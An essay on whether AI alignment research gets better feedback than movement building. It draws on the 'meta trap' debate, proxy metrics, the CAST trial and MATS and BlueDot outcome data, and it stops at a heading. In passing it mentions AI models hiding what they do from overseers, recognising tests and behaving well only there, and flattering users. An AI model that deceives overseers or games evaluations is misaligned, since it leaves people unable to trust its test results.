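# Does alignment research get faster feedback than movement building?

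## What is the feedback-loop objection, and what is the reply?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may outperform those people. It is a central part of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI catastrophes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Object-level research, or direct work, is work on the problem itself, through alignment experiments, theory or policy analysis. Movement building brings people, skills or support to the problem through courses, fellowships, student groups and outreach. Recent writers also call it field-building or capacity-building.

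An engineer might have to choose between two offers. One is a place on a laboratory team that tests whether AI models hide what they are doing from their overseers. The other, from a university group, is to run a course that would train twenty people a year to do such tests. The laboratory work would give her results within weeks. If she ran the course, she might wait years to learn whether any graduates had done useful research, let alone research they would not have done without her. People do face this choice. In its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports many cases of people who left promising technical or policy careers and did more good as fieldbuilders, though its evidence is individual career stories. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* presents the same option to people who already hold technical or policy roles.

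In either job, the engineer would most like to know whether her work lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe. Evidence of that is the ground truth. Anything she can measure sooner and use in its place, such as a benchmark score or a graduate's first job, is a proxy signal. The feedback-loop objection is that movement building deserves less effort, from her and from everyone else, because its signals are slow or weak.

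### The meta trap

The objection comes from a dispute among effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. They called work "meta" if it recruited others to a cause instead of serving the cause directly. Peter Hurford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a meta trap but we can avoid it*, acknowledged the appeal of such work but worried about how many steps it involved. Hurford's example was a donor who pays a staff member to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new student chapters, the chapters recruit students, and the students graduate and give to good charities. Hurford had funded a version of this plan but still thought that each added step was another place it could fail.

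Suppose the plan has five links and each holds four times in five, independently. All five then hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the plan must do about three times as much good when it works to match one that is certain to work. It may well do so. Hurford accepted that some meta projects might have the highest expected value, and proposed extra scrutiny for long chains and a personal 50–50 split of donations between meta work and direct charities. A separate fear was that a movement might recruit people only to recruit more people, like an imaginary "Club Club" whose meetings are all about advertising Club Club.

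Neither fear is in itself about feedback, because the people running a chain can fix it if they see it break. The feedback-loop objection needs the further claim that they would not notice, and readers of Hurford's post gave some support for it. David Moss pointed out that when many organisations, articles and friends are all persuading the same people, it is very hard to know how much any one of them contributes. Another reader observed that a charity running fundraising experiments could check the money raised against criteria it had set beforehand, but that most meta work allows no such check. Stefan Schubert drew the opposite lesson, arguing that because direct work has more visible effects, people are biased towards it and neglect indirect ways of making progress.

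Benjamin Todd (2015) answered Hurford a month later in *Why we need more meta*, mostly on the question of quantity. Todd estimated that effective altruists spent less than 5% of their resources on meta work and guessed that the right share was 10 to 20%. Hurford's even split, applied to the whole movement, would therefore have meant a tenfold expansion of meta work. Todd also thought Hurford was criticising a narrow category, since most meta work at the time was research into priorities or marketing for particular causes, and very little of it promoted effective altruism in the abstract. Finally, Todd made the multiplier argument, citing organisations with decent evidence of having moved ten times as much money as they spent. This argument matters most here because a ten-to-one ratio is a feedback signal, though someone has to calculate it.

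### The chain of impact and the chain of metrics

Much of Rohin Shah's *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016) concerns how far to trust such numbers. Shah coordinated local effective altruism groups at the time, so the criticism applied to Shah's own work. The post describes a "chain of impact". At the top, a team at the Centre for Effective Altruism supports local groups. The groups persuade people to pledge donations or change careers, the donations reach charities, and the charities do the good that the chain is meant to produce. Nobody at the top can see that good directly, so each organisation tracks a number that stands for success at its own level. These numbers form a "chain of metrics": how many large groups there are, how many pledges each group produces, how much money pledgers give, and how cheaply a charity can deliver a bed net.

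Shah saw two ways for errors to grow along the chain. First, if every organisation is somewhat too optimistic, the errors multiply. Four successive estimates that are each 25% too high give a figure for the final good that is about 2.4 times too large. Second, people work towards whatever they count. A support team that counts large groups may encourage big speaker events and count vaguely interested students as members. A group that counts pledges may offer free food and apply some social pressure, and get pledges that soon lapse. Shah thought that weaker versions of this might be happening, not that all of it was. The last link in the chain, the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, might also chase a flawed metric by choosing places where nets are cheap over places where malaria is worst, but one could still be confident that it was doing a lot of good.

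Credit is also hard to assign. Shah imagined a woman called Alice who will do an extra $2,000 of good after meeting five organisations, each of which spent $1,000 on her. Each organisation may correctly conclude that she would have done nothing without it, and so report a return of two to one, although together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the usual method can also undercount. In their example, a careers workshop raises three people's chances of taking a pledge by ten percentage points each, which is enough to make one of them sign. She truthfully says on the form that a later talk would have persuaded her anyway, so the workshop gets no credit. Shah answered that the example worked only because it assumed such small effects.

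The two of them could not settle the matter, for a reason close to the objection's main point. Shah wrote that an outsider could not tell whether a pledge organisation was pursuing its metrics at the expense of doing good, "since all I can see are its metrics." When Shah could check a figure, it came out lower. One evaluation estimated that starting new local groups was worth $187 to $1,270 per hour of staff time. Shah lowered that range to about $167 to $890 by counting the twenty or so hours that volunteers would put into each group, and then to around $200 by guessing that more groups had gone silent than the evaluation assumed. Shah still judged the project worthwhile.

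Shah still supported movement building, and wrote in the post that most meta charities were doing great work and should get more money than they had. Shah worried that funders might overpay in future because of impressive ratios that left out the downsides. Five years later, Shah said the post's biggest weakness was that it never showed that any of the traps had occurred.

The explicit appeal to feedback came from the comments. On 21 December 2016, a reader suggested that a community might learn more by concentrating on direct work, possibly because object-level work "might have better feedback loops". The reader offered this as plausible and left open how to model a community's learning. The next day, a commenter went further, arguing that informal recruiting, such as persuading an aunt to give to a better charity, is easy and often valuable, but that the easy cases soon run out. In the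 commenter's view, the remaining cases yield less and give slower, more ambiguous feedback, so people can carry on without noticing that the returns have gone. The commenter considered full-time meta work the hardest kind to do well and the easiest to do harm with, because it puts the movement's reputation at risk.

### The objection as an argument

Put together from these pieces, the objection runs as follows.

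1. Work with slow or weak feedback drifts: its errors last longer and do more damage before anyone corrects them.
2. Movement building has slow or weak feedback.
3. Object-level research has better feedback.
4. Therefore the next hour or dollar should go to research and not to movement building.

The conclusion is about what to do at the margin, so an objector can hold it and still be glad that some courses exist. The three premises are not enough to establish it. Someone could accept all of them and still choose a course over an experiment, because they think a well-run course does enough extra good to outweigh some drift. The objector must also assume that the difference in feedback is large enough to outweigh any such difference in expected benefit. Shah, who had documented much of the evidence for premise 2, still wanted more funding for the work and so evidently did not make this assumption.

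Premise 3 needs particular care because "object-level" changed its meaning when the argument moved from global health to AI safety. Hurford and Shah were chiefly comparing recruitment with charities that hand out bed nets, and randomised trials show that bed nets reduce child deaths. The engineer's alternative to running a course is alignment research, for which there is no such trial. *Now what*, an essay on field-building in AI safety, repeats the older worry: recruiting two people like oneself does double one's impact, but if everybody reasoned that way, nobody would be left to do object-level work. That warning still applies to alignment research because it concerns the proportion of people doing each kind of work, but a claim about feedback may not.

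A reader made nearly this point in a 2016 comment on Shah's post. The reader said that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) resembled meta work in several of the ways Shah had listed. It also consisted of many activities of unequal value, and people were unsure what would have happened without them. Shah had already acknowledged that the counterfactual was a problem for such work. In the 2021 retrospective, Shah proposed dropping the category "meta" and asking which properties of a piece of work expose it to which trap. One such property is a long chain of impact, which work other than recruitment can also have.

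### The parity reply

According to the parity reply, premise 3 is false because alignment research, theory and governance work get no better feedback than movement building on whether they reduce the risk of catastrophe. Someone who gives this reply can still accept that poorly monitored work drifts and that movement building is poorly monitored. For the engineer's experiments, ground truth would be evidence that they had made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, she won't know whether her results helped prevent one, and if one does, she will find out too late to use the information. In the meantime she relies on proxy signals, as she would if she ran the course.

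Researchers in the field make similar admissions. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, an essay for safety researchers, says that the field's basic questions are unsettled and that "the feedback loops are terrible". It also says that researchers who cannot explain why alignment is hard cannot tell whether a given project matters. These are a practitioner's judgements, not measurements, but they come from the field that premise 3 is supposed to favour.

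According to the reply, the absence of ground truth is a reason to withhold effort from both research and movement building, or from neither. The objection therefore doesn't help the engineer choose between the two jobs. Courses might still be a poor use of her time for some other reason.

### Faster, more valid, or better disciplined

Whether the reply works depends on what "better" means in premise 3, since people use the word to make at least three different claims and tend to confuse them.

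One of them is that research has a shorter delay between an action and some signal about it. The engineer changes a training procedure on Monday and has a score by Friday, whereas a graduate of her course may need a year to find a job in the field. The parity reply does not answer this claim, because that reply is about ground truth, which the score does not provide.

The validity claim is that research signals, whenever they arrive, track the outcome that matters more closely than movement-building signals do. The parity reply disputes this claim. Fast signals are not necessarily valid. If the engineer hands out a questionnaire at the end of each class, she will have her ratings the same evening, but they may be a poor guide to whether anyone will go on to make AI safer. The comment of 22 December 2016 asserted both a lack of speed and a lack of validity in the phrase "slower, more ambiguous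 feedback loops". The previous day's comment did not specify how the feedback loops of direct work might be better.

An objector can also concede much of both points and argue instead from discipline, meaning whatever exposes and corrects errors when ground truth is missing. A theorist who publishes a proof learns nothing about the probability of a catastrophe, but a stranger can read the proof and find a gap in it. Another laboratory can repeat an engineer's experiment and fail to get her result. On this version of premise 3, research is the safer bet because other people can show that it is wrong. Movement building could have some discipline too. Shah praised 80,000 Hours for publishing individual cases of people whose plans it had changed, which let outsiders examine more than the totals. Shah also raised the idea of an independent evaluator for meta charities, but was not confident that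 one would be worth the cost when so little money went to them.

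## What makes feedback useful, and is faster always better?

Besides speed, at least four properties of feedback affect how much anyone can learn from a result. Suppose the engineer changes a training procedure so that a model will hide less from its overseers, then scores the model on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Validity is how well a better score indicates lower risk. Noise is the variation she would see if she ran the same test again, for instance because the model may answer the same question differently. Frequency is how many scores she can collect in a month. Attribution is whether she can trace a better score to her own change rather than to something else, such as a colleague swapping the training data in the same week.

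Each weakness needs a different remedy. She can reduce noise by repeating the test and averaging the scores. Repetition won't improve validity, because if the model has learned to recognise the test and behave well on it, it will keep doing so. To attribute a result to her change, she needs a comparison, such as a second model trained in the same way but without the change. A long delay hurts mainly when she has to decide something before the result arrives or will repeat a mistake many times in the meantime.

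### Kind and wicked environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for recognising typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He would feel a patient's tongue and predict the disease, and he was always right, because his hands were carrying typhoid from one patient to the next. He got plenty of feedback, and all of it seemed to confirm his skill because he didn't realise that he was causing the illnesses he predicted.

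The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes to the right actions, and "wicked" if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) also required kind feedback to be timely, and pointed out that taking one action can prevent a person from learning what another would have led to. Timeliness alone is not enough. The education writer Didau quotes Hogarth's comparison of a meteorologist, who promptly and accurately learns how each forecast turned out, with an emergency-room physician, who also gets prompt news but typically only of how patients respond in the short term.

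The 2015 paper focuses on how well the situation in which people learn matches the one in which they will use what they learned, and contains little about speed. Its main example is a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. If new candidates resemble past ones and the test is merely imprecise, the environment is kind. It is wicked if the manager hires only high scorers and so never sees how the others would have performed. It is also wicked if the people hired get excellent mentors, because their good work may then owe more to the mentors than to whatever the test measured. Someone who picks applicants for a training course is in much the same position.

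Hogarth and colleagues concede that a kind environment with a lot of noise can be harder to predict than some wicked ones. Random error shrinks as cases accumulate, but where the mismatch is systematic, "observing larger samples might not help."

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives speed a larger role. Kahneman had long studied how intuition fails and Klein how experts such as fire commanders use it well, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed on two conditions under which a professional's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that an infant has a dangerous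 infection before blood tests show it. People who pick individual stocks fail the regularity condition. A trader can watch the price change every second without getting any better at predicting it, because there are no valid cues to learn.

People may not notice that they lack such skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible value, yet he felt he understood each candidate as well as before. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality, so people can become very sure of a judgement based on weak, repetitive evidence. They also describe "fractionated expertise", where a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at closely related ones. Financial and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback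 on short-term judgements while their feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The engineer could become an excellent judge of which training changes raise a benchmark score and feel just as sure, with much less reason, about which changes make a catastrophe less likely.

These conditions apply to intuition, the quick judgement people make without working through the reasons. They do not limit what an organised study can discover. In a well-known medical case, a trial with under a year of follow-up found what thousands of doctors could not have learned from experience.

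### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors develop extra, premature heartbeats, and those who do are at greater risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed they would save lives. According to *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, a guide for patients, doctors used these drugs widely in the 1980s. Heart rhythm was an attractive proxy for survival because an electrocardiogram could show that the heartbeat had returned to normal long before anyone could count deaths.

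The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the inference. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first checked whether any of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed each patient's arrhythmia. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had done so in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomly assigned those 1,727 to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo, so the comparison included only patients whose drug had already passed the quick test.

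Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Moricizine had not shown the same excess of deaths, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the study continued with that drug alone.

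A doctor could hardly have discovered this from her own patients. Among twenty such patients, she would expect about 0.6 deaths in ten months if none took the drugs and about 1.5 if all did. One extra death among twenty people with damaged hearts could easily be due to chance, and she would have had good reason to attribute it to the heart damage. Each electrocardiogram would also have reassured her. The investigators needed about 1,500 patients to distinguish the effect from chance, and a placebo group to show that the drugs caused the extra deaths.

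The premature heartbeats did predict death, but the mistake was to assume that reducing them would reduce deaths. A signal can predict an outcome well until people start acting on the signal. One trial cannot show how often this happens. The NIH, the American government's medical research agency, treats the case as a warning about proxy measures, but adds that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of later practice, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from heart-attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions. So a fast, plausible proxy may or may not be a good guide, and in medicine people can find out by counting deaths.

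### When a slow signal overtakes a fast one

Most proxies are probably partly valid. A small calculation shows how useful such a proxy is. In this example, a team wants to know the true value of a safety method, on a scale where 0 is the average for methods of its type. Before the team sees any evidence, its uncertainty about that value has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean).

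Suppose each reading of a fast proxy equals the true value plus two errors. The first is the mismatch between what the proxy measures and what matters, which has variance 1 and is the same in every reading. The second is noise, which also has variance 1 but is drawn independently for each reading. A slow signal has no mismatch, but its noise has variance 4 per reading.

If the team averages n readings, the noise shrinks and the mismatch stays. Writing m for the variance of the mismatch and s for the variance of the noise, the average has an error variance of

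V = m + s/n.

The team should not take this average at face value, since an extreme reading is probably in part an error. It should multiply the average by some weight w between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the resulting estimate is

(1 − w)² + w²V,

where the first term is the part of the true value that the team has shrunk away and the second is the error it has let in. This is smallest when w = 1/(1 + V), and putting that weight back into the expression gives

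remaining uncertainty = V/(1 + V).

With one fast reading, V is 2 and the remaining uncertainty is 2/3. More fast readings can bring V down toward 1 but no lower, so the uncertainty never drops below 1/2.

| Number of readings | Uncertainty left by the fast proxy | Uncertainty left by the slow signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 |

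Which signal is better depends on when the team has to decide. Suppose a fast proxy gives a reading every week and a slow signal gives one every six months. After a year, the slow signal has reduced the uncertainty only to 0.67, which the proxy achieved in the first week. After four years, the slow signal is well ahead. The team can also use both, and if their errors are unrelated, an endless supply of fast readings provides exactly as much information as four slow ones.

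The proxy does more harm if the team forgets about the mismatch, because the team will then treat all the error as noise and trust the average more with every reading. After ten readings, it will believe its expected squared error is 0.09, but the real figure will be 0.92. That is barely better than knowing nothing and worse than the 0.75 it would have had by stopping after the first reading.

The formula assumes that the team knows all the variances, that the mismatch averages zero and is unrelated to the method's true value, that the noise is independent from one reading to the next, and that the method does not change. It also assumes that nobody picked the method because it scored well on the proxy, since that would favour methods whose mismatch raises their score. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, V/(1 + V) is the exact variance of the team's updated beliefs. Otherwise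 it is the lowest mean squared error that a weighted average can achieve. It is also generous to assume that the slow signal has no mismatch.

Internet companies face this problem in practice because they run many experiments on their users and cannot wait years to see how each one affected the business. They call the outcome they really want the "north star". *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a method for Netflix that averages a fast proxy with the north star, giving the north star more weight as an experiment gets larger. The better the proxy, the more experiments the company should run and the smaller each one should be.

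A measure that reacts quickly often tracks the goal less well. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that proxies that are more sensitive in the short term tend to be worse at detecting changes in the long-term goal metric. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) scores a proxy by the correlation between its estimated short-term effect and the true long-term effect, so a proxy scores lower if its estimates are noisy or if its true effect is a poor match for the long-term one.

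The true outcome can also be a poor guide if people measure it too soon. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 70 measures on one online platform, where the north star was a measure of short-term profit. Only about 10% of the variation in the north star's measured effects reflected real differences between experiments, compared with 76% for the median candidate proxy. In the units of the example above, the north star's noise had a variance of about 8.6, more than twice that of the slow signal. The paper's explanation is that companies choose a north star because it captures something slow and consequential, which short experiments measure badly. This problem also affects anyone who dismisses fast feedback in favour of waiting for the real outcome.

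But these companies can check their proxies against past results. Chou estimates how closely the proxy follows the north star from past experiments in which Netflix measured both. AI safety researchers can't do this for a benchmark, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, some averted and some not, to check it against. The engineer has to guess the size of the mismatch, and whether fast readings are better depends on that guess. If the mismatch had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, fast readings could bring the uncertainty down to 0.09, and it would take forty slow readings to do as well. An objector who could show that research proxies have a small mismatch would therefore have a strong case for preferring research because of its faster readings.

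### Three ways of judging research

A mismatch is easier to notice in some kinds of research than in others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. He was asking whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, which is hard to achieve if nobody can tell good work from bad.

Work is easiest to judge in what he calls "number-go-up" domains, where the main question is whether a crisp quantitative measure improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Some safety work is like this, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users. His scheme doesn't cover outreach, though outreach also has numbers that can increase, such as how many graduates are placed in jobs.

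In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes biology, physics and mathematics, people ask whether an experiment was interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks humans have a fairly strong record of answering them, with clear progress and considerable consensus among experts. He credits this record to experiments and formal methods such as proof. Fields look weaker to him where these are harder to use: neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. He places much of alignment research in normal science and calls it empirical alignment research. However, his optimism is about recognising good research, and people can correctly judge an experiment to be excellent even when its result has little bearing on whether a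 catastrophe will happen.

"Conceptual research" is work that people must evaluate without much help from experiments or formal methods. They think about it, argue and come to a view, but they never get to check that view against a known answer. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes AI oversight proposals that nobody can yet test, accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and overall safety strategies.

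Carlsmith thinks people judge conceptual work poorly. His main evidence is that they disagree about it much more widely, and for much longer, than people do in the experimental sciences. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good, so an AI company that wanted a system to match the best human experts would first have to decide who they were. The lack of a revealed answer helps explain the disagreement. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, it also means that people who judge conceptual work have little chance to learn which of their judgements were sound. Carlsmith still believes that philosophy and ethics have made progress and that careful thought gives some signal, though a weaker one than he would like to rely on.

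One reply is that normal science also involves a lot of conceptual thinking, since scientists have to decide what their measurements mean. In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong, Carlsmith agreed, but said that scientists have rich empirical feedback to check their thinking against. His historical comparison may also make the record of conceptual research look worse than it is, because people tend to stop calling a question philosophy once they find a way to test it, so the questions that keep the name are mostly unresolved. He describes something similar in alignment, where researchers can now test hypotheses about deceptive models that used to be purely theoretical. But later tests are little help to people who have to act on an argument before those tests exist, and Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if people must evaluate it before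 it can be tested.

Conceptual research sometimes gets quick feedback. A theorist who shows a colleague an argument may hear an objection within an hour, sooner than an engineer gets a benchmark score. But the theorist and the colleague may then disagree for years, because neither can produce a result that the other would have to accept.

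## How soon does a movement builder learn whether the work is working?

If the engineer ran the university course, she would hear her students' reactions as quickly as a theorist hears a colleague's objection. People who recommend this kind of work see this as one of its advantages. 80,000 Hours writes that fieldbuilding tends to produce "fast, concrete feedback", since an organiser can survey the people a project reaches and use their answers to improve the next version. Asya Bergal, who funds such projects at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, quotes her colleague Trevor Levin in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Levin thinks the work often has "shorter feedback loops than other types of work".

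If they are right, movement builders wait no longer for a signal than researchers do, and the objection fails if it is only about speed. But Levin was explaining why people find the work rewarding, and the 80,000 Hours guide also says it means working hard on something "whose impact you may never fully see". Both remarks can be true because an organiser gets several signals at very different times. The delays below are approximate, and the one for later work is a guess.

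| Signal | Typical delay | What the organiser still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' ratings | Hours to weeks | Whether they will act on what they learned |
| Completion and final projects | One week to five months | Whether they will work in the field |
| A job in the field | Six to eighteen months | Whether they would have got there anyway |
| Quality of later work | Two years or more | Whether that work lowers the risk |
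| Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Perhaps never | |

The time between someone's first involvement and their first useful work varies a great deal. One commenter under Bergal's post had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work in less than a year. Marius Hobbhahn took longer. In 2015, in his first week at university, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. A movement builder who checked on him in 2016 would have found him studying cognitive science, and he did not begin safety research until 2022. He joined the research fellowship MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

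### What a course can learn in a few months

BlueDot Impact runs online, discussion-based AI safety courses. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reviewed one of them in the month it finished. Half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in the previous round, and BlueDot considered 56% of the projects high-quality, up from 42%. So 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, nearly double the 15% in the previous round.

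This is what 80,000 Hours means by fast feedback. Between the two rounds, the team had started keeping people in the same group for the project phase, given them templates, asked them to set goals and shown them examples of good projects. Jones thought these changes had probably helped people keep attending, but was unsure exactly what had helped, since the team had made them all at once. Attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because the course was now a week longer. A comparison group would have helped explain both results, but BlueDot had only the previous round to compare against, which had different people and a different course.

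The same team found that cheap clicks didn't mean cheap applications. An application cost about £1,575 through Reddit and £76 through LinkedIn, although a click cost only 17p on Reddit and £1.67 on LinkedIn. Anyone judging by clicks would have moved the budget to Reddit. BlueDot could correct the mistake quickly because applications arrive soon after clicks. If a highly rated course attracts people who never contribute anything, the correction may take years.

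Jones explains why BlueDot relies on ratings, attendance and projects. BlueDot wants more people to have a positive impact on the world's most important problems. But even with perfect information about graduates' impact and BlueDot's share in it, the team would see changes slowly, because many graduates need further training before they achieve much. It therefore assumes that higher ratings and better projects are improvements, all else being equal. All else may not be equal, because participants could give excellent ratings to a course that fails in other ways. One facilitator suggested that the techniques on the course did not help people understand the fundamental problems of alignment, and the ratings could be excellent even if the facilitator was right.

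Ratings also come only from people who stay. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It thinks one bad impression rarely makes someone give up on AI safety, but says the most capable people may be easier to discourage because they have high standards and good alternatives. If an organiser puts off the most capable student in a group, the organiser's average rating might go up because that student is no longer there to give a low one.

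### The multiplier argument

The main case for movement building is that its benefits may be large enough to make up for such blind spots. Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's career. She says the second option nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact, but that the argument depends on how good their own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

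A rough formula shows how much has to go right. Let n be the number of people the engineer teaches, c the probability that her course causes any one of them to have a career in AI safety, and q the value of such a career compared with the research she gives up. Teaching is better if

n × c × q > 1.

If she teaches twenty people a year for ten years, n is 200. If each career is worth half as much as her own research would have been, c needs to exceed only 1%. That threshold is low, which explains why so many people find the argument persuasive. Although she can count n, it is hard to check whether c exceeds 1%, because she can't observe the careers her students would have had without the course.

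80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot, which by its count had reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven. Nearly 1,000 of those people now had full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, chosen to look modest. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a full calculation would have to account for alumni who later leave the field, those who have yet to join it and the work of course facilitators, but considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

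The count of 1,000 is equally consistent with other values of c. If c is 30%, BlueDot caused 300 of those careers, and if c is 1%, it caused ten. Ten would still be more than the seven careers its staff could have had in direct work, so the multiplier argument holds even with a large error in c. It fails if most of the recruits took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, or if their work did harm. A wide range for c also does little to help someone decide which of two courses to run.

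BlueDot's more recent figures don't narrow the range. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports more than 10,000 people trained, a team of 20 and $71 million raised. BlueDot says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course, but it doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it counted. The 80,000 Hours figures imply that about 14% of the people BlueDot reached had full-time safety roles. The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because not everyone who starts a course graduates and BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. But neither shows how many people changed direction because of a course, and both could include people who already worked in AI safety when they enrolled.

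### Asking people what influenced them

One way to estimate c is to ask people in the field how they got there. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff of AI companies and safety organisations. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. In reply, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference.

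Bergal warns against taking this at face value. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents may also have thought of programmes funded by Coefficient Giving because it was running the survey. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to what works now. 80,000 Hours gives the figure as "over 60%" without these cautions.

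The survey also mostly covered people for whom something had worked, which limits what an organiser can learn from it. University groups got 82 mentions. That would be impressive if 300 students had joined such groups and much less so if 30,000 had, but the survey results would look the same in both cases. The results also exclude any students who came to one meeting and stayed away from the field as a result.

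Two of the career stories that Bergal collected also show that naming an influence is different from saying what would have happened without it. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He credits a call with 80,000 Hours, among other influences, with leading him to try AI safety without first being certain about it. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants, guessed that people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had brought forward her own interest by about six months, which then led to a summer fellowship. Six months is 5% of a ten-year career, though it could matter more if the most important decisions about AI are only a few years away. Bergal says that she cherry-picked the stories to some extent, so they show that large effects happen but not how often.

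Some of her colleagues in research have judged MATS favourably in hindsight. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad existed, and that any rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had "gotten wrecked by posterity". His opinion carries some weight because he works in research rather than movement building. But he was judging the quality of research, several years after someone had to decide whether to start MATS.

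### What became of the MATS alumni

MATS gives newcomers a mentor, a stipend and a group of fellow researchers. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful.

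A later figure looks much less reassuring. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS wrote that its alumni now held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, which would put 11% of the people in either kind of job in capabilities. The survey's ratio was about 35 to 1, excluding independent researchers.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that alumni drifted into capabilities work. Survey respondents classified themselves. Those on safety teams at the large AI companies generally chose alignment, but some also ticked capabilities. The commenter referred to data that followed careers over time but did not say which jobs counted as safety, which alumni the data covered or how independent researchers were counted.

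The survey's figure also depends heavily on a few replies. MATS first published it as 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people concerned had finished the programme too late to be in scope and another two had replied after the cut-off for the statistics. Including those two late replies would raise the share to 4.1% and lower the ratio to about 12 to 1, so two people account for most of the gap between the old figure and the new one. MATS considers the 4.1% figure misleading because it leaves out other alumni who also replied late. About 85 other alumni never replied. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6%.

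Even with better definitions, a count of jobs would still miss a lot. Someone who joins a safety team in March and leaves exhausted in September counts as one placement, and so does someone who stays for ten years. A lawyer who retrains as a mediocre programmer counts as much as one who finds a role that needs a lawyer. Bad management can waste a good researcher's time for months while the programme that trained her reports a success. To learn any of this, an organiser would have to ask participants long after the course had ended.

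Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, adds that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme had only asked their participants. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines weak and strong effects. In addition, 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests to Thomas-Walters that they were already so motivated that many would have entered alignment research anyway.

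In September 2026, almost five years after its first round, MATS was directing tens of millions of dollars a year but admitted that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". The admission appeared in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement for someone to build a reliable record of what its fellows go on to do. MATS set counterfactual, marginal impact as the standard for the new analyst.

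### Randomised trials of career advice

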